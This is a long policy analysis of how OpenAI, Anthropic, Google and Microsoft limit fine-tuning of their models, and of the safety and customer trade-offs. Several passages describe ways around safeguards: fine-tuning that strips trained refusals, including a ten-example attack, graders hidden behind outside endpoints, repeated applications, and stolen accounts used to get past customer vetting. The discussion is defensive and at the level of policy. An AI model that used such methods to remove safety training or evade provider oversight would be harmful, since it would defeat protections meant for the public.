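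These are a handful of posts by people annoyed enough to write them, so we can't tell from them how many customers lost something they needed. But the complaint about migration is sound, because customers can't take the fine-tuned weights to another provider. They keep only the training data, which may work on a different model, but they will have to train and test that model and probably rewrite some of the data. OpenAI offers to discuss dedicated capacity, which in some cases lets a developer keep using a model after its shutdown date. That is more likely to help a large company than someone writing characters.

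Microsoft treated its own customers more gently. In February, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) told existing customers in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that they could keep training both models on Microsoft's service. By then, hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions. Such heavy use by so few customers fits the idea that fine-tuning matters a lot to a few companies and not at all to most.

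### Stated reasons and outside guesses

OpenAI's public notices give the dates of the wind-down but no reason for it. OpenAI gave its reasons in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats" and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. A customer who posted parts of the email on OpenAI's forum copied only the passages about timing, so the wording of the reasons rests on Sawers, who was writing for Tessl, a company that sells tools for the alternatives to fine-tuning.

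There is no mention of safety in any of the published passages or in the notices that OpenAI added to its old launch posts, including the notice on the August 2024 post in which it had promised to keep investing in customization.

Outsiders have mostly guessed that a shortage of computing capacity explains the decision. Latent Space's *The End of Finetuning* (2026) argued that the decision made sense if OpenAI was extremely short of the chips that run its models, and placed it in a series of cuts to side projects that had begun with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Customers on the forum guessed that chips were scarce and that OpenAI wanted to save money. OpenAI's other announcements give some circumstantial support to the idea that it was narrowing its range, but they don't show that a chip shortage was the reason. In March 2026 it announced the end of its video service for developers, and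 in June the end of three more developer products, including one for testing models and one for building agents.

OpenAI decided by August 2025 not to offer self-serve fine-tuning of GPT-5, and in May 2026 it decided to stop offering it for older models as well. The email explains the later decision. Safety is not a very plausible unstated motive for that decision, because GPT-4.1 was more than a year old and OpenAI had already accepted the risk of letting customers fine-tune it. Low demand and the cost of running the service are better explanations. Safety is a much more plausible motive for holding back GPT-5, because a customer who removed the refusals would have gained a more dangerous tool. But this is a guess, since OpenAI did let approved customers train GPT-5 and may simply have wanted to save engineering effort.

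The wind-down does not show that OpenAI concluded fine-tuning is too dangerous to sell. Safety may still have played a part, since companies rarely list every reason in a notice to customers.

### Whether better models make fine-tuning unnecessary

If OpenAI's stated reasons are right and apply generally, much of the dispute about frontier fine-tuning goes away, since developers would give up little by withholding it. The argument is roughly that customers fine-tuned older models to make up for specific weaknesses, but newer models have fewer of them, and a good prompt can deal with most of the rest. A prompt also takes minutes to change and can usually be moved to the next model, while a fine-tuned model takes time to build and is lost when its base model is retired. So fine-tuning is no longer worthwhile for most customers.

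The first part of this fits OpenAI's own history well. In 2023 OpenAI recommended fine-tuning to make models follow instructions (always answering in German, for example), produce reliable formats, and match a company's tone. The need to fine-tune for formats went away first. By August 2024, two weeks before it opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, OpenAI had added a feature that made its models' answers reliably fit a structure the customer specified. Getting a model to always answer in German is now easy too. Tone is harder to describe in a prompt, and it was what the customer who wrote characters was complaining about.

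The claim about cost is also partly true, but whether fine-tuning saved money depended on OpenAI's prices and on which model the customer would otherwise have used. OpenAI's most successful early testers cut their prompts by 90% through fine-tuning. For a customer who could do the same with a 2,000-token prompt and a 100-token answer, each request in August 2023 cost 0.32 cents on ordinary GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.40 cents on the fine-tuned version, because OpenAI charged eight times as much per token for fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning saved this customer money only if the alternative was GPT-4. After OpenAI cut its prices in November 2023, the same requests cost 0.22 and 0.12 cents, so fine-tuning nearly halved the bill.

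One of the main reasons to fine-tune had been to save money on repeated instructions. The job site Indeed, for example, used fine-tuning to cut its prompts by 80%, and went from under one million messages a month to about 20 million. OpenAI later removed much of this advantage. In October 2024 it introduced a discount for parts of a prompt that it had recently processed, and from November 2025 it could keep those parts ready for up to 24 hours. A customer who sends the same long instructions thousands of times a day no longer pays full price for them each time.

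Practitioners quoted by Sawers broadly agree. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant, thinks that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, argues that most companies now improve the "harness" instead, meaning the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Sawers also cites Jeremy Howard, one of the inventors of modern fine-tuning, who admitted in 2023 that he still didn't know how to fine-tune language models properly. But Howard still recommended training models further, using a different method that involves large amounts of text.

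Falling demand is the weakest part of OpenAI's case. By May 2026 the best general model a self-serve customer could train was more than a year old. Customers were choosing between a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and an ordinary GPT-5.5, and many understandably chose GPT-5.5. Their choices show that a newer model often beats an older one with extra training, but not whether a fine-tuned GPT-5.5 would beat an ordinary one, which is the comparison that matters for offering fine-tuning at the frontier. OpenAI may have caused part of the decline it reported by leaving its newer models off the platform.

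Another argument is that newer models will need more adjusting. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) points out that the big developers concentrate on a few uses, above all coding, and train their models to work inside their own harnesses, so the models may do worse in other harnesses. It gives the example of Mario Zechner, a programmer who struggled to get particular behavior out of GPT in an open-source harness called Pi. One programmer's experience isn't much evidence, and the essay concedes that strong coding and reasoning may solve most other problems anyway. But the mechanism is plausible, and if it's right, a model could improve every year on its developer's benchmarks while becoming less suited to some customers' work.

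The behavior of the most demanding customers suggests that fine-tuning is not finished. Voss describes a small elite, including the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, that trains models more than ever, using its own specialists and computers. Latent Space also reports that both companies have increased their reinforcement fine-tuning, which they do on open-weight models. Such companies have expert staff and plenty of data from their own products, so their experience may not carry over to an insurer with ten years of claims letters. Their example also shows that when a developer withholds fine-tuning, some of the demand moves to models that no provider controls.

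So OpenAI is probably right about the typical customer, but wrong if it meant that nobody gains from fine-tuning a strong model. It is harder to say how much the exceptional customers gain from fine-tuning the most capable models, because measuring this requires fine-tuning a current model and comparing it with the original. OpenAI's self-serve customers have not been able to do that since GPT-5 came out, although some companies with special access have, including users of Microsoft's licensed model weights.

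## Anthropic and Google: fine-tuning of smaller or older models

Customers could fine-tune OpenAI's flagship for 23 days before OpenAI released a stronger model. Anthropic and Google, by contrast, have mostly let customers fine-tune models that were smaller or older than their best. Customers can still adapt these models to their work, and anyone who removes a model's refusals gets a weaker tool than the frontier model would have been. Neither company seems to have announced this as a rule, and both may have adopted it for commercial reasons.

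### Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock

Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest and cheapest of Anthropic's three Claude 3 models. In July 2024, Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced that customers could fine-tune it through Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that offers many companies' models. Customers at first had to request access from Amazon, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2024). Fine-tuning for Haiku became generally available on November 1, 2024. Bedrock offered only supervised fine-tuning for the model.

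Anthropic tested the method on moderating comments in internet forums. Fine-tuning raised Haiku's accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6% and cut the tokens needed per query by 85%. The result is impressive, but sorting comments into categories is about the most favorable task one could choose, and Anthropic compared the fine-tuned Haiku only with the ordinary one. According to AWSInsider's *Amazon Bedrock Users Can Now Tailor Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku Model*, Amazon suggested that a fine-tuned Haiku could match or beat the larger Claude 3 models on a customer's own task. If that is often true, customers lose little when a developer keeps its larger models closed to fine-tuning.

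Anthropic gave no reason for offering only Haiku, and AWSInsider noted that neither company had indicated whether the other Claude 3 models would follow. Anthropic claimed that its fine-tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs. It published no measurements with the claim. If the technique works that well, the safety case for stopping at Haiku is weaker, but we don't know whether Anthropic stopped there for safety reasons.

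### How the Haiku offer ended

It is hard to find out whether customers can still fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, lists the offer as current based on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. In July, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Haiku among the models that customers can fine-tune.

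Both were out of date. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that Amazon gave Haiku "Legacy" status in its Oregon region on March 10, 2026, and customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs on a Legacy model. Amazon offered fine-tuning of Haiku only in Oregon, so the offer ended that day. Customers could keep using versions they had already trained until September 10, 2026, when Haiku reached end of life there. The ordinary model stayed available in a few other regions until November, which may have added to the confusion.

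Haiku was the only Claude model in Amazon's table. Unless Amazon has added another since July, customers in late 2026 cannot fine-tune any Claude model on Bedrock. AWS's *Anthropic*, a catalog of the Claude models on Bedrock, includes two newer small models, Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5. A rule that small models are safe enough to fine-tune would presumably have covered Haiku 4.5, so Anthropic either had a different rule or had none and didn't renew the product.

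### Google's flagship and the gap after it

Google used to offer fine-tuning through both the Gemini API, its service for individual developers, and Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. The Gemini API lost its last tunable model in May 2025, though Google promised in *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* that fine-tuning would return at some point. Google renamed Vertex AI to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in April 2026.

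In November 2025, Vertex AI customers could fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro while it was still Google's leading model. Google then released Gemini 3 and for months offered no fine-tuning for it. Anthropic never offered fine-tuning of its leading model on Bedrock.

This caused trouble for customers who had built products on 2.5 Pro. A customer with fine-tuned 2.5 Pro models in production wrote in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a spring 2026 post on Google's cloud forum, that they expected Google to shut down the base model on June 17 and had nothing to move to. In *Request*, Ollar asked on behalf of a personality-classification startup whether there was an approval list for fine-tuning Gemini 3.1. Someone who ran a Korean document-editing service added that they expected to have to start the "painful process" of moving to another company's models. A Google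 representative directed them to their sales contacts or a different forum. In *Allowlist request*, Dev_Team1 wanted to fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for live interviews after getting as far as they could with prompting.

Google did eventually fill the gap, though only with models from Flash, its smaller and faster line. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* give the dates:

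- On May 20, 2026, Google opened supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with what it called limited support.
- On June 15 it added reinforcement fine-tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash as a public preview, and a week later supervised fine-tuning of the same model.
- On October 19 supervised fine-tuning of 3.5 Flash and two Flash-Lite models left preview.
- On November 20 Google added Gemini 3.8 Flash.

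Google announced no fine-tuning for any Gemini 4 model, or for any Pro model after 2.5. The customer planning around June 17 would have had to wait until June 22 for open access to supervised fine-tuning of a Gemini 3 model, and that was a preview. Gemini 3.5 Flash may well have suited this customer better than 2.5 Pro, since small models improve quickly. But the customer couldn't have used that access to retrain, test and replace its model by June 17.

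Fine-tuned models have also become more expensive to use relative to ordinary ones. From Gemini 3 on, a fine-tuned model costs 1.5 times as much to use as the ordinary version, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. For requests of the same length, fine-tuning a small model instead of using a large one saves money only if the large model costs more than 1.5 times as much as the ordinary small one.

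### The lag at both companies

The table shows the tunable model's lag, measured as before. Haiku's release date comes from AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*. The other Claude models' release dates come from their version names, and the 2026 Gemini models' dates come from Google Cloud.

| Date | Strongest model open to fine-tuning | Developer's strongest available model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku (on request) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99 days |
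| November 1, 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 223 days |
| Early November 2025 | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 565 days |
| Early November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 days |
| October 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon | 147 days |
| November 20, 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Carbon | 69 days |

Google describes both Argon and Carbon as frontier models, and if Argon is the stronger of the two, the last figure falls to 41 days. Either way, Google's lag is far shorter than OpenAI's, which was 583 days that week. Anthropic's lag cannot be calculated after March 10, 2026, because there was no longer a model to measure from.

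Haiku was the weakest model in its family at release, so it was further behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet than 99 days of progress would suggest. This is also true of Flash models, to a lesser degree. "Smaller" and "older" are separate restrictions. By late 2025, the model Anthropic offered for fine-tuning was both, while the one Google currently offers is smaller but only about eleven weeks old.

### How the Future of Life Institute graded the practice

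The institute's index has an indicator called "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", but doesn't score it separately. The institute records what fine-tuning each company offers, and a panel of experts considers this alongside evidence on other indicators before giving the company one grade for a whole area of safety. Keeping its best models closed to fine-tuning therefore doesn't automatically raise a company's grade.

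The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) recorded that Anthropic offered fine-tuning of the "older and smaller" Claude 3 Haiku and Google of Gemini 2.0 Flash, both with safety measures in place. The winter edition came out on December 3, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). By then Google was offering fine-tuning of its flagship, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was a much bolder offer, but the index described Google's safety measures in the same words as in July.

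This follows from how the institute defines the indicator. In the 2026 edition, it distinguishes fine-tuning on a company's own platform, where "core safety filters remain active", from releasing the weights, and adds that supervised fine-tuning preserves the core guardrails. The filters do stay in place, but fine-tuning may still remove the model's trained refusals, as Qi and colleagues found on OpenAI's platform in 2023. So the index is useful for distinguishing closed from open-weight models but is little help in deciding which closed models a company should let customers train.

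The grades can't settle that either, because fine-tuning is one of nine indicators in the institute's Current Harms area, and each expert decides how much weight to give it. In 2026 Anthropic got a B- for this area and Google DeepMind a C. Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its frontier model without protection against tampering, got a C-. Meta got a D- and xAI an F, though both keep the weights of their frontier models private, so other things evidently mattered more to the panel.

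### What a weaker model prevents

The case for the practice depends on marginal risk. Suppose someone had got past Anthropic's protections in early 2026, just before the offer closed, and turned Claude 3 Haiku into a hacking assistant. They would have had a small model whose training data ended in August 2023 and which could write about 4,000 tokens at a time. On the same Amazon service, they could have fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that was probably more capable. They could also have downloaded Llama and trained it at home, with nobody monitoring them. It's hard to see what risk the Haiku offer added by that point.

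This approach also has practical advantages. If the model is old as well as small, the developer has had months to see how people misuse it. And the developer doesn't have to decide which customers to trust, so a startup like Ollar's can begin training as soon as it has data.

But offering only weaker models for fine-tuning does little to prevent harms that don't require much capability. A model doesn't need to be near the frontier to encourage a depressed teenager to hurt themselves, or to write a thousand abusive messages. Fine-tuning can accidentally remove refusals from small models too, so the developer still has to test the fine-tuned model and filter its answers.

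### A limit that rises with the frontier

I suspect few people would object to customers fine-tuning Claude 3 Haiku today. But a rule of this kind keeps the models that customers can fine-tune a fixed distance behind the frontier, and those models can become more dangerous as the frontier advances. Suppose a developer allows fine-tuning of each model L months after release. Customers will be able to fine-tune the first model that would be seriously dangerous without its refusals once it has been out for L months. So the rule delays the problem by L months, and its value depends on what happens during the delay.

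The delay might be enough if defenders use the time well. The Future of Life Institute reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits, some for $50 a run or less. If software developers fix most of the flaws that a model like Mythos can find, letting people fine-tune a model of that strength a year later will be less dangerous. This argument is less convincing for biological weapons, because a method for making a pathogen doesn't stop working when better models come out.

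In the other case, open-weight models catch up within L months. Someone who wants a dangerous model without refusals can get one anyway, so the developer's offer of fine-tuning adds little risk. A sensible lag would therefore be at least as long as open-weight models take to reach the same level, and a developer applying this rule would have to keep measuring that time.

Google's 69 days look short by this standard, and Google's own decisions give some reason for concern. On September 16, 2026, it released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a version of 3.8 Flash trained further for cybersecurity, only to approved customers. Nine weeks later it made supervised fine-tuning of the ordinary 3.8 Flash generally available. Google apparently thinks at least one specialized version of this model is too sensitive to offer to everyone. These decisions may be consistent, since Google surely has better data and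 methods than most customers, and it can still monitor what a customer's model does. But the risk depends on how close a skilled customer could get to the Cyber version, and we can't judge that from the fact that 3.8 Flash is no longer near the frontier.

Anthropic also keeps some safeguards on models it has replaced. Its Cyber Verification Program lets approved organizations use certain Claude models for defensive security work with some of the usual restrictions lifted. When the program reached Google's platform in September 2026, the models included Claude Opus 4.7, although Anthropic had already released Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The restrictions on Opus 4.7 still applied to everyone else. This suggests that Anthropic doesn't consider a model harmless as soon as a better one exists, though the program doesn't involve fine-tuning.

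A developer could instead set an absolute limit, and allow fine-tuning of any model that would stay below a certain level of danger even with its refusals removed. This seems better in principle because the limit wouldn't rise just because the frontier did. It also takes more work, since someone has to fine-tune each model with hostile intent and measure what it can do. I suspect the relative rule is popular partly because a developer can apply it just by checking a model's age.

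### Old models and their customers

Customers who fine-tune an old model also get less time to use it. Claude 3 Haiku was available in Amazon's main regions for 911 days, and 233 of those had passed before fine-tuning left preview. Customers then had 494 days to train new versions. For the last six months they could only use versions they had already trained, and AWS warned them to expect higher prices for the last three months.

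When Haiku 3 became unavailable, Bedrock offered no newer Claude model for fine-tuning. Some customers probably found that an ordinary Haiku 4.5 worked as well as their fine-tuned Haiku 3, so they lost little beyond the effort of switching. Those who still needed fine-tuning had to switch to a model other than Claude. Google's customers faced a similar choice in spring 2026, but only temporarily.

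A developer could avoid much of this by promising to open a successor to fine-tuning a few months before it closes the old model. That would have spared the 2.5 Pro customers most of their difficulties. It would also commit the developer to raising the capability of the models it lets people fine-tune, whether or not the next one is safe to offer. A longer lag makes fine-tuning safer to offer but leaves customers with models closer to retirement, so a developer can't satisfy both concerns by adjusting the lag alone.

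Amazon also retired open-weight models on the same service. By October 2026, it had shut down four of the seven Llama models in its July table and given the other three Legacy status, which closed them to new training. But customers can download the Llama weights and train them again on another company's machines, which isn't possible with Claude 3 Haiku.

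## GPT-5 fine-tuning for approved customers

Anthropic and Google limited the risk of fine-tuning mainly by choosing which models customers could fine-tune. With GPT-5, Microsoft has also restricted which customers get access. Since late 2025, those it approves have been able to train the model with reinforcement fine-tuning on Foundry, its cloud platform for building AI products.

Vetting customers lets a developer offer a stronger model than it would be willing to offer everyone. Whether this works depends on how well the vetting separates harmful customers from the rest, and on how much of the danger comes from harmful customers.

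### From research program to gated release

OpenAI restricted access to reinforcement fine-tuning from the start. In December 2024 it invited research institutions, universities and businesses to apply for early access, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Launches Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Research Program on Day Two of Presentation Series* (2024). Five months later, any organization that passed an identity check could train o4-mini. VentureBeat reported the price as $100 per hour of training. McKay reported at the time that OpenAI planned to extend access beyond verified organizations, but a year later the company began closing the platform.

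Microsoft released fine-tuning for GPT-5 more slowly. In December 2025, *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025*, by a Microsoft employee posting as AliciaFrame (2025), described a private preview for o4-mini and GPT-5 that customers could ask to join. It covered "agentic" reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model can use the customer's own tools during a task. On May 30, Microsoft (2026) moved GPT-5 fine-tuning from preview to "gated GA" (general availability). General availability normally means that anyone can buy the product, but here each customer still needed approval. The change brought stronger compliance guarantees and a service-level agreement, so that companies could rely on the service in production.

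By then GPT-5 was no longer near the frontier. GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 were already generally available on Foundry, according to Microsoft's retirement schedule. The lag for approved customers, about 260 days in May, reached 467 days on November 17, 2026, when Microsoft put GPT-6.2 Astra on general sale. Microsoft was therefore vetting customers to fine-tune an older model, so we can infer only a little about vetted fine-tuning of a current one.

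The offer was probably still open in early December 2026, though it has little time left. In June, Microsoft's documentation listed it as generally available but "by invitation only", and in its roundup for July and August, Microsoft announced new models but no change to GPT-5 fine-tuning. OpenAI will remove GPT-5 from its own developer service on December 11, but Microsoft's June schedule kept the base model on Foundry until February 6, 2027. Microsoft generally lets customers train a model at least until the base model retires.

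A company approved on the day of the gated release could count on about eight months of training. It may be able to use its trained versions for longer. Microsoft planned to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini running for a year after it retired the base models, but its June list of fine-tuned models did not include GPT-5.

### What applicants have to show

OpenAI has published much more about the ID check that customers had to pass to fine-tune o4-mini than Microsoft has about the approval needed to fine-tune GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* reported in April 2025 that an applicant needed a government-issued ID from a country OpenAI supports, and that one ID could verify only one organization every 90 days.

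OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two checks in place by August 2026. Identity verification requires a physical ID and sometimes a selfie. Business verification can require the organization's legal name, address, registration or tax number, and information about its activities or intended use of OpenAI. OpenAI may compare these details with official records and run "compliance or risk screening". Some products require separate approval even after an organization has passed.

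Business verification goes a little further than an identity check because it can include questions about intended use. But a dishonest applicant can claim a respectable use, so OpenAI would have to compare the answer with what the customer does later.

In its May announcement, Microsoft told new customers to request access to GPT-5 fine-tuning through its model catalog, but in its June documentation it told them to contact their Microsoft account team. Neither document gives any criteria, so an applicant can't tell from them whether Microsoft requires a minimum size, excludes certain uses or expects customers to have their own safety staff. Microsoft was similarly vague when GPT-5 came out. Customers had to register even to use the ordinary model, and Microsoft granted access according to its own "eligibility criteria".

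We can't tell whether Microsoft's approval of customers for GPT-5 fine-tuning is a safety review, a sales decision or a way of rationing computing capacity. There is some circumstantial evidence for rationing. In May 2026 Microsoft offered GPT-5 training in only two regions, while customers could train o4-mini from more than 13, as Microsoft had announced in April. If Microsoft is mostly rationing capacity, it might turn away a careful small company and accept a careless large one, so its approval wouldn't be much of a safeguard.

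Keeping some criteria private is reasonable because harmful applicants could tailor their applications to them, but this applies much less to criteria that are hard to fake. For example, Microsoft could announce that it requires a registered company, two years of ordinary use without violations, and a named person responsible for the fine-tuned model. This would help a fraudster very little.

### Checks on the training data and the finished model

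Microsoft lists GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 in its description of its data screening and model tests, but not GPT-5. It may well run the same tests on GPT-5, or better ones. Whether it uses the same tests or better ones matters because a stronger model increases the danger most in areas like hacking and biological weapons, which the four categories of harm listed earlier don't cover.

The tasks in a reinforcement fine-tuning job can look harmless even when the grader rewards harmful behavior, so a provider would have to check the grader as well. Microsoft could inspect some graders, such as those customers write in Python, which run on its machines without network access and can be at most 256 kilobytes long. But Microsoft has also been testing "endpoint graders", which send the model's answer to an outside server and receive a score. Microsoft can see the scores but not the rule that produced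 them. For these jobs the provider has to rely more on knowing the customer, so approval matters more than it would for supervised fine-tuning, where the provider can read every answer in the training file.

However, Microsoft offered only reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, which rules out the ten-example attack that Qi and colleagues used. An attacker would need a grader that reliably recognizes the behavior they want. This is probably not a large obstacle, since another language model can do the grading.

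Microsoft designed its checks to protect customers' privacy. It does not store training data for them, and it logs only whether each finished model may be deployed. A customer whose job fails can try again, so an anonymous attacker could use each failure as feedback. If Microsoft knows who the customer is, repeated failures by one company give it a reason to ask questions, even though it has few other records to investigate.

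A provider could also use what it knows about a customer to avoid rejecting legitimate data, but Microsoft doesn't seem to have done this. A customer writing as Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, explained that Microsoft had already approved their organization to change its content filters. Microsoft's data check still stopped their training job because it found 70 violent entries. The organization needed those entries to build a classifier, so it couldn't just delete them. Its approval covered the filters on a model in use and didn't affect the check before training.

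### What approval can and cannot prevent

Approval works best against anonymous misuse. Someone who wants to fine-tune GPT-5 to write malware has to link the attempt to a company, a payment record and a contact person. Many will give up or download an open-weight model instead. This still benefits Microsoft, but the public benefits less, to a degree that depends on how much better GPT-5 would have been at writing malware.

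Approval also keeps the number of customers low enough for people to review unusual jobs. Microsoft's spending limit protects customers' budgets but doesn't restrict what they can train. The service pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job when it has cost $5,000, and the customer can then resume it with no further limit.

A contract can forbid particular uses, require the customer to test its model before release and make the customer pay for damage. Liability is weakest against people who set out to do harm, because they can sign through a shell company that has no money or license to lose. It is probably more useful for making honest companies careful, since a bank, for example, has both to lose.

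Fine-tuning for approved customers still requires care because an honest company can weaken a model's refusals by accident, and approving the company does nothing to prevent this. The company may then offer the model to people whom nobody has vetted. For example, Decagon, one of the fine-tuning customers AliciaFrame quotes, builds AI agents that can handle millions of customer inquiries.

Approving customers also leaves gaps for stolen accounts and insiders. Someone who steals an approved company's credentials can fine-tune models under its name. A chemist at an approved drug company has a login and a plausible reason to train a model on chemistry, and may know exactly what to ask for. OpenAI's identity check covers the person who submits the ID, but other people at the organization may run the training.

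Better login security and separate records for each user would help here, and so would an alert when a job looks very different from the use the customer described. A provider could do all of this without vetting customers, but the alert works better with vetting because the provider then has a description to compare the job with.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,010 organizations apply to fine-tune a model, and that 10 of them intend harm. A check catches a share c of the harmful applicants and wrongly refuses a share f of the legitimate ones. Then:

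harmful applicants approved = 10 × (1 − c)

legitimate applicants refused = 1,000 × f

| | No check | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful applicants caught (c) | 0% | 80% | 90% |
| Legitimate applicants refused (f) | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Harmful applicants approved | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Legitimate applicants refused | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Chance that at least one harmful applicant gets in | 100% | 89% | 65% |

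The lenient check stops eight harmful applicants and turns away 50 legitimate ones, or about six for each harmful applicant stopped. The strict check stops one more harmful applicant and turns away another 100 legitimate ones. If each legitimate company turned away loses $20,000 by having to use something else, the lenient check costs these companies $125,000 per harmful applicant stopped, and stopping the ninth costs them $2 million. Spending $2 million is far too much to prevent a spam campaign but might be cheap if it prevents an attack on a hospital network.

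The bottom row is 1 − c¹⁰, assuming that the check catches or misses each applicant independently. This row matters most when any one of the ten applicants would cause a disaster if approved. The lenient check then reduces the chance of disaster only from 100% to 89%, and a check would have to catch about 99% of harmful applicants to bring it below 10%. Vetting therefore looks much more effective against fraud and spam, where stopping eight of ten offenders prevents most of the damage, than against a biological attack.

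Allowing repeated applications lets more harmful applicants through. If a harmful applicant can apply three times, and the lenient check independently has an 80% chance of catching them each time, they get in with a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so about five of the ten would succeed instead of two. This is a good reason to limit retries, as OpenAI has done, though the limit also hurts honest applicants who fail because of a blurry photo.

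The example leaves out deterrence. If half of the harmful organizations never apply because they would have to identify themselves, the lenient check lets in one instead of two, without refusing any more legitimate companies. A provider can't see this benefit in its statistics, because organizations that never apply don't appear in them.

### Small firms and foreign researchers

Wrong refusals probably do the most harm to small companies. Large companies have registration documents in order, lawyers to read the terms and an account manager at Microsoft they can call. A three-person startup may have none of these, so telling it to contact its account team does not help much.

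People have complained on OpenAI's forum about failing the identity check for reasons that seem unrelated to safety. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, an applicant blamed a language mismatch in the software that read their documents. They were told that OpenAI did not support retries and that its support staff could not reset the process. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, someone reported being rejected on their first attempt even though their account details matched their ID.

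Unhappy applicants are the ones who post, so these threads don't show how often applicants are wrongly refused. But OpenAI's own guidance confirms that an applicant may have little recourse. As of August 2026, nobody could manually override a result, and OpenAI gave no further details about individual decisions. It said some applicants might get a retry or an appeal, and those it turned down could keep using the access they already had.

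OpenAI excludes researchers in countries that are not on its supported list, whatever their purpose, and warns that using its services from those countries may lead to a blocked account. Cost is another obstacle. OpenAI's program for researchers with limited funds offers up to $1,000 in credits, enough for ten hours of o4-mini training at the launch price. By contrast, OpenAI gave companies in its Pioneers program help from its own researchers.

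An organization's size is at best a rough guide to risk, which makes this pattern harder to defend. Large organizations have more to lose from a scandal, but they also have more employees who might misuse access and more accounts for someone to steal.

Defenders of vetting can reply that a developer may start with a small group of customers and widen it as evidence accumulates. This is reasonable, since a developer can admit more customers later but can't undo harm an early customer has already caused. OpenAI's history provides some support. The company expanded access from selected partners to any verified organization in five months, and Microsoft made o4-mini fine-tuning generally available that autumn, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Foundry* (2025).

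GPT-5 is a less encouraging example. Microsoft had a public form for requesting fine-tuning access in December 2025, but access was "by invitation only" in June 2026. That hardly looks like widening access, even if Microsoft approved more customers in the meantime. Microsoft also plans to retire GPT-5 18 months after its release, and a cautious company could easily still be gathering evidence by then.

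The provider could get around this by using evidence from one model to decide who can fine-tune the next. A company that had fine-tuned GPT-5 for a year without trouble could get early access to its successor, and if the first group of small firms caused no problems, the provider could admit more of them. To make the promise credible, Microsoft would have to publish figures such as how many customers it has approved, how many of their models failed its tests and how many cases of misuse it has confirmed. It could publish these without revealing any customer's data.

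There is little public evidence on how much fine-tuning GPT-5 would help a company, and so on how much a refused company loses. None of the customers in AliciaFrame's success stories is identified as having trained GPT-5, and Decagon says that smaller models, once fine-tuned, did better than larger state-of-the-art ones. The Decoder reported that in OpenAI's original demonstration, a fine-tuned o1-mini beat the ordinary o1, a larger and more expensive model, at identifying genes. If this is typical, a company refused GPT-5 could do nearly as well by training o4-mini.

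By late 2026, however, new customers probably couldn't train o4-mini either. OpenAI had closed its fine-tuning platform to them in May, and under Microsoft's June schedule they could train o4-mini on Foundry only until October 16. GPT-5 was the only other OpenAI model on Microsoft's June list for reinforcement fine-tuning. Unless Microsoft has since added another, a new company needs an invitation to use reinforcement fine-tuning on an OpenAI reasoning model.

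## Microsoft's licensed model weights

Microsoft's approved customers could train GPT-5, but they never held its weights. Microsoft has offered more access to the models it builds itself. On June 2, 2026, less than a month after OpenAI announced the end of its self-serve platform, Microsoft introduced Frontier Tuning, which lets a company train a Microsoft model by reinforcement learning inside the company's own controlled environment. In November, Microsoft announced MAI Licensed Weights, a plan to let selected companies license the weights of a model built by its Microsoft AI (MAI) division, adapt them and run them in Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

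Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued at the June launch that companies should do more than consume a frontier model, according to Constellation Research's *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place*. Microsoft also had commercial reasons for the launch. The Stack, a technology news site, read it as a declaration that Microsoft would not replace its dependence on OpenAI with dependence on Anthropic. A customer whose tuned model runs only in Azure also has to keep paying for Azure to use it.

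### How Frontier Tuning works

The customer supplies its documents, conventions and records of how its staff do a task. These go into a reinforcement learning environment, a practice version of the workplace where the model attempts tasks using imitations of the company's tools. For example, a tax model could prepare the same return a thousand times without filing it.

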